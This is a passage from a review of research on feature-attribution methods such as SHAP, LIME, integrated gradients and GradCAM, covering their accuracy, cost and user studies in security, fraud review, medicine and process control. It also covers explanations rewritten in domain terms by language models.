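In an early comparison of both families, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt four security systems that use neural networks. Drebin+ detects malicious Android apps from features such as the permissions they request, and DAMD detects them from their raw code, which can exceed 500,000 instructions. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 features, and VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in short pieces of source code.

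The researchers compared plain gradients and integrated gradients with three methods that only need to run the model: LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA. LEMNA was designed for security and fits a mixture of linear models where LIME fits one. Integrated gradients used 64 steps, or 256 for VulDeePecker, while LIME and LEMNA used 500 random variations of each input.

The accuracy measure was a deletion test, which set removed features to zero or to a neutral instruction. The stability measure was the overlap between the lists of top features from three runs of each method on the same inputs. Each list had ten features, or 50 for DAMD. In the table, lower is better for the four deletion scores, and an overlap of 1 means the lists were identical.

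| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average overlap | Average seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.29 | 180 |

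Integrated gradients was the most accurate of the five methods on three systems and almost tied with LIME on the fourth. SHAP took 16 times as long as integrated gradients and was less accurate on all four systems. LEMNA was by far the slowest, mostly because of DAMD, where it took more than 11 minutes per app. The reported times for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA exclude the time spent creating the varied inputs and running the model on them.

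The fastest method was not the best, however. The plain gradient did nearly as well as integrated gradients on Drebin+ and Mimicus+ but much worse on the other two systems, where integrated gradients took about 60 times as long but was far more accurate.

SHAP's poor results probably reflect too few samples more than a fault in Shapley values. On DAMD, its lists of the top 50 features had an average overlap of only 0.007 between runs, so nearly every feature changed. More samples or a better estimator would have made SHAP more stable and might have made it more accurate, but the study did not test this.

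LIME, SHAP and LEMNA fit a regression to variations of the input, and they need some of those variations to change the model's prediction. Deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. As a result, too few variations changed the prediction for the regression to work properly on more than 65% of the Drebin+ data, and more samples may not have solved this. For one harmless app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero.

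The study also included layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit backwards through the network while keeping the total constant. It was nearly as accurate as integrated gradients and needed only one backward pass. Its explanations could also be much shorter. For one malicious app, LRP scored 14 instructions above a chosen threshold, while LEMNA scored 2,048 above it.

Warnecke and colleagues recommended integrated gradients and LRP for security work. Both methods require access to the network's internals, so for analysts without that access, the researchers also tried training a copy of the network on its predictions and explaining the copy. About 70% of the copy's top ten features matched the original's for Drebin+, and about 55% for Mimicus+. The researchers judged this approach better than using LIME, SHAP or LEMNA.

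The study is from 2019, before most of the improved Shapley estimators, and its accuracy results come only from a deletion test. Such automatic scores also do not predict analysts' judgements. But its main result fits later evidence. The slower method did not consistently do better in the FastSHAP image tests or in those by Bilodeau and colleagues either.

### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

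Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only the model. If a network diagnoses disease from a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, a faithful attribution highlights the watermark. This is useful for finding the fault, but it doesn't identify a sign of the disease.

Correlated features lead to a less obvious version of this mistake. Suppose an outcome depends only on x1, and x2 is a copy of x1 in the data. One model might use x1, another x2, and a third the average of the two. All three make the same predictions on the data. With a zero baseline and an input of (1, 1), their exact Shapley values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). Each set of scores is faithful to its model, but only the first matches how the outcome arises.

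Researchers often treat attributions as facts about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% presented the explanations as evidence about real relationships, such as which phone features customers prefer. In leading journals the share was about 16%.

To find out how often such conclusions would be right, they simulated 81 data sets from known formulas. The data sets had 10, 20 or 30 features and varied in how strongly the features were correlated and how many squared terms and interactions the formula had. For each data set, they searched through several types of model and explained the best one.

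Each explanation was tested for direction and strength. The direction test checked whether a feature's score moved the same way as the true outcome when that feature changed slightly. The strength test measured the rank correlation between the importance of features in the model and in the true formula. For SHAP, the true importance came from applying SHAP to the formula, so the strength test shows whether the model caused errors in the SHAP explanation, but not whether SHAP's definition of importance is right.

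SHAP and LIME both did well on average, and SHAP was better at recovering direction, but both did badly on some data sets. SHAP's rank correlation fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases. LIME's direction score also fell to about 0.5, which is close to guessing when the only choices are up and down. Users with real data have no known formula to check an explanation against, so they cannot easily tell whether it is accurate.

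Model accuracy mattered a great deal. A five-percentage-point increase was associated with an average rise of 0.104 in SHAP's direction score, which runs from 0 to 1. But accuracy alone was not enough. Wang and colleagues trained ten models on each data set with accuracies within three percentage points of one another, and the models' explanations sometimes disagreed sharply. In one data set with 20 features, a feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Strong correlation between features did more than any other property of the data to make explanations misleading.

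More computation for each explanation made little difference. Increasing SHAP's background set from 500 to 2,000 rows had no significant effect on either measure. Averaging the explanations of the ten models did not remove the bad cases, and the paper's text and appendix are inconsistent about whether averaging improved or worsened SHAP's direction scores.

SHAP was hundreds of times slower than LIME. Its roughly 1.25 million explanations took an average of 30 seconds each for some models and 90 for others. Together they took about 27.6 days on a server running 30 processes in parallel, or more than two years for a single process. LIME needed about 0.1 seconds per explanation and finished in a little over an hour. SHAP recovered direction better on average, but it was no more reliable than LIME in the worst cases for strength.

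Comparing several models was a better use of computing time. When the ten models' SHAP rankings agreed with one another, they also tended to agree with the true formula, with a correlation of 0.79 across data sets. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless as a guide, with a correlation of 0.09. Ten models can still share the same mistake, so Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations only to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Explaining ten models takes about ten times as long as explaining one, so a faster explainer would make this check much more practical.

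## Whether more accurate attributions help people

People understand a model less well when its explanations highlight the wrong part of the input. However, controlled studies have not shown that people benefit from the smaller gains in attribution accuracy that extra computation usually produces. Shapley explanations have not consistently helped people more than gradient explanations, and some have made people more confident without making them more accurate.

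### Explanations with known errors

SHAP and integrated gradients differ in appearance as well as accuracy, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of accuracy. Baer, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) by building artificial explanations and controlling how wrong they were.

Participants saw a jagged line of 200 points and predicted whether a simulated AI would put it in class A or class B. Each line was a random walk with a peak (class A) or valley (class B) added along a stretch of 30 points. The random walk had similar peaks and valleys, so it was hard to tell which peak or valley had been added. A heatmap that looked like a feature attribution highlighted the 30-point stretch but did not show whether to expect a peak or a valley there.

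To make an explanation less correct, the researchers moved the highlight sideways. At 100% correctness it covered the right 30 points, and at 85%, 70% and 55% it was off by about 4.5, 9 and 13.5 points. They randomly assigned 200 people to these four levels. Each person made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it. Guessing would average 50% accuracy.

| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right pattern |
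|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

The next table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation among participants. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

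| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 100% | −6.6 points | −14.8 to 1.7 | −0.31 |
| 70% and 100% | −14.6 points | −22.2 to −7.0 | −0.76 |
| 55% and 100% | −16.5 points | −24.0 to −9.0 | −0.87 |
| 70% and 85% | −8.1 points | −14.2 to −1.9 | −0.51 |
| 55% and 70% | −1.9 points | −7.0 to 3.2 | −0.15 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 percentage points, or about three of the 20 test questions.

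Even fully correct explanations helped only some participants. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 got at least 80% of the answers right, while many others stayed close to guessing. When explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than slightly lowering everyone's score.

Some participants predicted the AI well but could not explain it. Of the 23 high scorers at 100% correctness, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 55% correctness, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group did little better than chance. At 100% correctness, 59% agreed.

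### Why this does not set a safe level of error

The study was too small to show that an attribution can be 15% wrong without doing any harm. If the true loss at 85% correctness is 6.6 points, a study would need about 125 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it with the same kind of test.

Further errors may still be harmful even though results were similar at 70% and 55%, because participants at 70% were already within five points of guessing and their accuracy had little room to fall. The same errors might reduce accuracy more in a task where people start with higher accuracy. Every participant also received some explanation, so we can't tell from the study whether the misplaced highlights misled people or just failed to help them.

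Baer and colleagues measured how much a highlight overlapped a known region, so these percentages can't be converted into estimation error for Shapley values. All four groups saw heatmaps with the same amount of random noise. Moving the highlight is more like using an unsuitable value function than adding sampling noise, so the study supports choosing a faithful method more than drawing more samples.

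### Eight Shapley definitions in fraud review

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of value function matters to people who review risky cases. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. They trained an amortised explainer for each of eight value functions, so every explanation took one forward pass, and showed all the explanations in the same format.

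The study had 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from a private data set of card payments and four public data sets on credit, income and maternal health. For each case, participants saw the data and the model's risk score. Most reviews also included a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with short written reasons generated from them. Participants then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

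The researchers reported the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio above 1 means the odds rise. For example, an odds ratio of 1.58 raises a 50% chance to 61%. The table compares accuracy and confidence with those in reviews without an explanation, and clarity with that of the average explanation.

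| Value function | What replaces absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Random values within a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | Values from random rows of data | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
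| Conditional | Values from rows that resemble the present features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from rows with a chosen range of model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No value function had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The highest odds ratio, 1.19 for the joint-marginal version, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.82 to 1.74. If reviewers made the right decision 80% of the time without explanations, that interval would put their accuracy with explanations between 77% and 87%. The study could therefore have missed a useful improvement. Errors in the model's risk score reduced accuracy much more clearly, with an odds ratio of 0.19.

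Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions and barely changed with the uniform version. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that higher confidence without higher accuracy could lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The concern is reasonable, but they did not report whether explanations made reviewers more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, also found that explanations slightly raised clinicians' confidence with no significant gain in accuracy.

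The amortised explainers had the same running time for all eight versions, but their estimation error varied. The researchers compared each explainer with KernelSHAP run on many samples. They agreed on the most important feature 90% of the time for the zero baseline, but only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one. These last two versions nevertheless raised confidence the most, so explanations can increase confidence even when they often put the wrong feature first. The comparison doesn't show that estimation error caused the increase, because the two versions also differ from the others in other ways.

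### Automatic scores and perceived clarity

The explanations that did best on automatic tests were often confusing to people. The zero baseline had the best deletion score but the lowest odds ratio for clarity, 0.57. It also made a typical review take about 16% longer than one with no explanation. The filtered conditional version had the best insertion score and concentrated its scores on the fewest features, but its odds ratio for clarity was 0.68. Reviewers found the joint-marginal version clearest, although its insertion score was among the lowest.

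Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then compared the scores with the ratings case by case, adjusting for case difficulty and participants' experience. None of the automatic scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Confidence tended to be lower when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although many researchers assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. The interface never showed more than four features, which may have weakened any benefit of brevity.

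A developer looking for faults in a model may still want the explanation that scores best on a deletion test, even if reviewers dislike it. But a company cannot use that test to choose the explanation its reviewers will find clearest.

### Gradient and Shapley heatmaps side by side

The fraud study used only Shapley-value explanations. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, compared a gradient method, GradCAM, with three Shapley methods. Their own method, MorphoSHAP, divides an image into shapes such as circles and rectangles and treats each shape as a player. PartitionSHAP repeatedly splits the image into rectangles, and ShapBPT splits it into regions that follow the image's contents.

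The study had 43 participants and 150 photographs. In each trial, a participant saw one method's heatmap and only the highest-scoring part of the photograph, then picked the object from four options or answered "not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method. Participants guessed correctly 91.7% of the time with GradCAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP. GradCAM was also the fastest method timed, at 0.02 seconds per image, compared with 0.13 for MorphoSHAP and 0.29 for ShapBPT.

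With roughly 240 guesses per method, the ten-point gap between GradCAM and PartitionSHAP is about three times its standard error, if the guesses are independent. The two-point gap between GradCAM and MorphoSHAP could easily be due to chance.

GradCAM's lead over PartitionSHAP may come from the shape of the areas it highlights rather than from more accurate attribution. GradCAM usually highlights smooth blobs, while PartitionSHAP highlights rectangular blocks. People may recognise a dog more easily from one patch that contains its head than from several separate blocks, even if the blocks better reflect what the model used.

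The task also tests whether people can recognise an object, not whether they understand the model. Suppose a classifier identifies water birds by the water behind them. A faithful explanation would show mostly water, so people would find it much harder to name the bird than if an unfaithful explanation showed them its head.

Participants' preferences did not match their performance. When they saw the whole photograph, the correct label and all four heatmaps, they chose MorphoSHAP as the clearest and most accurate explanation 60.1% of the time and GradCAM 15.2% of the time.

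### Judging whether a prediction is right

In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) used a task that depends more on the model. Their 139 participants saw a photograph, its true label and an explanation of the model's prediction, but not the prediction itself. They had to judge whether the prediction was right, which it was half the time. Of the six types of explanation, five were heatmaps with the same colours, and the sixth was a list of the model's confidence scores for its top three classes, without the class names.

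| Explanation | Accuracy | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Cohen's d for accuracy, relative to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 69.8% | 75.2% | 64.4% | 0.84 |
| GradCAM | 60.3% | 78.4% | 42.1% | 0.46 |
| LRP | 58.3% | 74.8% | 41.7% | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 55.8% | 33.5% | 78.1% | 0.28 |
| LIME | 54.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.2% | 56.1% | 50.4% | 0.15 |

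SHAP helped participants catch mistakes mostly by making them suspicious of predictions in general. They judged the prediction wrong in 78% of the cases where it was wrong, but also in 66% of the cases where it was right. With GradCAM, participants accepted most predictions, including most of the wrong ones. SHAP would therefore have looked best in a study that tested only wrong predictions, and GradCAM in one that tested only right predictions.

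Labarta and colleagues found that confidence scores led to significantly higher accuracy than any heatmap, and that the heatmap methods were about equally helpful. Confidence scores need almost no extra computation, because the classifier already produces them with its prediction. They suit this task well because a low score directly indicates that the prediction may be wrong. However, they do not show which features the model used. The set-up was unusual, because people who use a classifier normally know its prediction but not the true label.

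Across the wider literature on heatmaps, the type of task seems to matter more than the explanation method. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found that heatmaps sometimes helped, but often had no effect or made performance worse. The choice of explanation method had surprisingly little impact. Heatmaps helped more often when people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its output, than when they had to classify the image themselves. In tasks about the AI, the benefits came mostly when its prediction was wrong, whereas in tasks about the image they came mostly when its prediction was right.

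### Where attributions helped

Attributions can help people predict what a model will do. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to use five features to predict an AI's decisions about wine quality, forest type or income. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw SHAP or LIME scores as positive and negative bars, and others saw only the positive scores. Those who saw both kinds of bar predicted the decisions better than those who saw no explanation. People who had practised with explanations also did better when they later made predictions without them, although the pattern of results varied between data sets.

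Part of this benefit comes from simple addition. Shapley values add up to the model's output minus its average output, so the total of the bars nearly reveals the decision. In a preliminary study with 20 students, everyone who saw positive and negative bars learned to add them up, often using only the largest ones. This requires no knowledge of wine. The improvement that remained without the bars is better evidence that participants learned something about the model.

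This kind of task is also a weak test of whether estimation error matters. Even noisy KernelSHAP scores add up to the correct total, so anyone who adds all the bars gets the same answer as they would from exact scores. Noise would matter more to someone who looks only at the largest bars or wants to know which feature to change.

Plain gradients do not sum to a fixed total, so they should be less useful to a person who adds up the bars. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested this only with simulated users, built to imitate real participants' strategies. The simulated users did worst with plain gradients and better with SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients also sum to a fixed total, so the result does not favour Shapley values over gradient methods in general.

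The 335 participants had all passed a comprehension test, which another 165 people failed. The results therefore come from people who could already read the charts, and a company could not expect every employee or customer to benefit as much.

Extra examples may help people more than a different attribution method. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), people predicted a model's decisions about equally well with SHAP and LIME. When they also saw cases that the model had misclassified and cases where changing the input would change the decision, their predictions improved with both methods and were better with LIME than with SHAP. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues improved people's understanding of SHAP, LIME, GradCAM and integrated gradients by letting them ask follow-up questions, without changing the attribution scores.

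## Whether explanations in domain terms help people

Specialists have to work out for themselves what attribution scores mean for a particular case. A surgeon may want to know whether a patient is likely to bleed heavily, and a machine operator may want to know why the recommended settings have changed. Researchers have therefore tried to translate the scores into the terms specialists use, often with a language model.

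People usually prefer explanations in domain terms, and clinicians in one experiment followed advice more closely when it came with one. The evidence that these explanations improve decisions is weaker. They slightly raised dermatologists' accuracy in one study, but in another they made members of the public more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

### Surgeons and physicians ordering blood

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. For each written patient case, they made a decision, saw a recommendation from a decision-support system, and then decided again. They worked through six cases with the recommendation alone, six with SHAP values added, and six with SHAP values and a clinical explanation added. The order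 of the three conditions varied between participants.

The main measure was the weight of advice:

(final decision − first decision) / (recommendation − first decision)

A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the recommendation, and 1 means the clinician adopted it completely. The table gives the average weights, along with questionnaire scores.

| Measure | Recommendation alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
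|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (8 to 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

If a clinician first ordered two units of blood and the system recommended six, these weights would mean final orders of 4.0, 4.4 and 4.9 units. SHAP values alone accounted for about half of the increase in the weight of advice and about two-thirds of the increase in usability.

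Trust and acceptance did not always rise together. In surgical departments, average trust rose from 25.1 to 30.9, but weight of advice, the measure of acceptance, did not change significantly (0.48 to 0.58). In emergency departments, weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83. These groups are small, but across all participants, trust, satisfaction and usability were correlated with acceptance. By contrast, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that intensive-care doctors who rated the explanations as more useful were no more likely to follow the system's suggestions for treating sepsis.

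Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good. If the patient in the example needed just two units, the clinician would order 2.0 units too many with the recommendation alone and 2.9 too many with the clinical explanation. The weight of advice measures how far clinicians moved towards the recommendation, whether or not it was right for the patient. Because the clinical explanation always came with SHAP values, we can't tell whether it would have worked as well without them.

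### What different specialists wanted

In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) set out to explain to operators of an ore-crushing machine why its recommended settings had changed. The machine crushes ore between two rolls, and an optimiser recommends their pressure and speed based on the size of the incoming ore and the production targets.

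GradientSHAP needs the derivative of the recommendation with respect to each input, but the recommendation comes from a search for the setting with the lowest loss, not from a formula. The researchers found the derivative without another search by using the fact that the slope of the loss is zero at the best setting. For example, if the loss is (p − x²)², its slope with respect to the setting p is 2(p − x²). This slope changes at a rate of 2 with p and −4x with x, so to keep it at zero, p has to change at a rate of 4x/2 = 2x as x changes, which is the derivative of the best setting, x².

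GradientSHAP's scores agreed almost perfectly with those from KernelSHAP, which must rerun the optimiser for every sample. GradientSHAP took about 8 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 363 seconds with 1,000 samples, more than 40 times as long. However, KernelSHAP was already stable with about 100 samples, which took 38 seconds, so GradientSHAP was closer to five times faster at similar quality.

GPT-5 then turned the scores into text, and three experts gave informal feedback. They found the explanations helpful and accurate, but they skipped the detailed breakdown of contributions and looked for the recommendation first. One reviewer with no background in SHAP could not follow the section on what the values meant. The experts also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". That rounding discards 1.8 bar, much more than the roughly 0.1 bar or less that a typical ore-size measurement contributed, so a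 more precise attribution would not have changed what they read.

Darm and colleagues removed the raw SHAP values and put a one-sentence summary at the top. The explanation still took its reasons from those values. In one example, the text says that a coarser target product lowered the recommended pressure by about 3.5 bar and coarser ore raised it by about 0.5 bar, for a net reduction of 3 bar. Feedback from three people can guide a redesign, but it doesn't show whether operators run the machine better with the explanation. The researchers plan a formal user study.

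Doctors may need less help understanding explanations than patients do. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a software package that sends SHAP values and charts to a language model, along with descriptions of the features and the purpose of the model being explained. Five laypeople and two doctors rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood explanations of a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests.

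| Explanation | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP charts | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Charts with generic text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Charts with text that uses the added context | 3.28 | 4.20 |

The added context raised the average rating, compared with generic text, by 0.64 among laypeople and 0.30 among doctors, who already knew what the blood tests measured and preferred short explanations. There were only two doctors, so a difference of 0.6 in one doctor's average rating would have been enough to produce their whole gain. The ratings also measure whether people felt they understood, not whether they actually did.

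Each request to the language model took about 15 seconds. TreeSHAP explains a small tree ensemble like this one in a fraction of a second, so a faster attribution algorithm would hardly have shortened the wait.

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP, and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and judged them largely by whether they would help an applicant exercise legal rights, such as contesting the decision.

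### Charts and text

Turning scores into sentences changes the format of an explanation as well as its content. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of the two using QCancer, which estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They compared SHAP with occlusion, which resets one feature at a time to a healthy baseline and records how much the estimated risk changes.

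With 15 features and one baseline, occlusion takes 16 model evaluations, while exact Shapley values take 32,768. The researchers made SHAP optional in their online tool because it takes more computing time.

Occlusion scores are easy to put into words, but they don't sum to the estimated risk. One patient had an estimated risk of 31.9%, which would fall to about 1% without difficulty swallowing and to about 10% without indigestion. Each symptom's score includes risk that depends on both symptoms, and the six scores shown to participants sum to 108 percentage points.

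The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each person saw SHAP charts and either occlusion charts or occlusion text, then rated their understanding and trust from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for occlusion than for SHAP charts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Explanation | Understanding, public | Understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
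|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion charts | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.57* |
| Occlusion text | 0.80* | 0.67* | 0.46* | 0.23 |

Members of the public reported almost the same understanding with SHAP charts as with occlusion charts, but their perceived understanding improved when the explanation was given as text. Students trusted occlusion charts significantly more than SHAP charts, which suggests that content mattered as well as format. The study did not include SHAP in text form because the researchers could not find a short wording that would represent it fairly.

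Participants also had to pick the correct description of what the percentages meant from four options. They did no better with occlusion than with SHAP. Only the students did reliably better than guessing, and only with occlusion. The text therefore made people feel they understood more but did not measurably improve their comprehension.

### Effects on diagnosis

Studies that record whether people reach the right answer test usefulness more directly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises earlier clinical research as showing that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. A large dermatology study suggests that the effect depends on how much the reader already knows.

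*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) was published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 under a different title. In its first experiment, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a GradCAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model in terms such as asymmetry and irregular borders. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI.

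| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They helped most overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. If it had been right half the time and the effects had stayed the same, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and showing the prediction alone would have lowered it by 3.0. The extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but the overall differences between the formats were not.

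The language model wrote reasons for whatever diagnosis the AI gave. When the AI mistook one harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation matched the mole's unusual shape and colour to the standard signs of melanoma. A dermatologist might have noticed that these signs were only partly present, but most laypeople could not have.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. The physicians did best without an explanation, but the difference of about 8 points was not significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better with the explanation).

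Written explanations helped physicians judge whether their own answers were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. This is useful because a doctor who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can order a test or ask a colleague. In the fraud study, by contrast, some explanations raised reviewers' confidence without improving their accuracy.

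The AI's wrong predictions barely reduced the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. Part of the reason may be that the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. Expertise probably did play a part, since 320 medical students given the same task relied on the AI more. Even physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own, and the increase was largest with written explanations.

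A familiar format can make wrong advice harder to reject. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with either no advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. One format listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, much as doctors do in practice. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. They followed wrong advice only 25% to 31% of the time when GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, and about 30% of the time when it gave a step-by-step explanation.

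Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the accuracy of its advice from 75% to 80%, which may explain some of the gain. The radiologists' advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was not statistically significant when they compared only cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in all three formats, though explanations had the least room to help in these cases.

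*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of domain terms. Its classifier learned from images in which dermatologists had marked the features they use to recognise melanoma, so it could name those features and show where they were. 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with only the AI's prediction, and later the same images with explanations as well. Their average accuracy across melanomas and moles rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or roughly one more correct diagnosis for every 36 images.

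The improvement was statistically significant, but of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Everyone saw the explanations on the second viewing, so some of the gain may have come from having seen the images before.

### Whether the words are true of the model

Studies of explanations in domain terms measured different things. Such an explanation can sound familiar to a specialist, be faithful to the model, or improve a decision, but doing one of these does not guarantee the others.

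| What was measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| How people rated the explanation or the system | *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*; Darm and colleagues; Dwiyanti and colleagues; Rago and colleagues |
| How far people followed the advice | *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*; Spitzer and colleagues |
| Whether people made the right diagnosis | Xu and colleagues; Spitzer and colleagues; Chanda and colleagues |
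| Whether the scores matched another attribution method | Darm and colleagues |

The last row comes closest to a test of faithfulness, but it concerns the scores and not the sentences written from them.

Ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites experiments in which people found explanations with no real content as satisfying as ones they could act on. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other clinicians liked SHAP partly because it agreed with their experience, but that agreement does not show that the explanation was faithful to the model. One clinician said of the top-ranked blood test, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance."

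A language model can also add reasons that the original model did not use. In an example from Dwiyanti and colleagues, the language model described a patient's high level of one liver enzyme as "possibly due to alcohol use". The liver model used only blood tests, age and sex, so it had no information about drinking. The comment is medically reasonable and might help a patient, but it comes from the language model's general knowledge.

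Such text can read well even when it isn't based on an attribution. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) used two language models to rate 660 generated explanations, some based on SHAP or LIME scores and others written without either. Including the scores improved only the rating for relevance to experts, and accounted for about 2% of the variation in it. The choice of language model accounted for up to 50% of the variation in some ratings. A high rating is therefore very weak evidence that the text reflects the attribution.

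Explanations in medical terms can also misstate what influenced a model's answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the clinical concepts that language models cited for their own answers had actually influenced those answers. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms had. The rate was highest for anatomical terms, at 31.8%.

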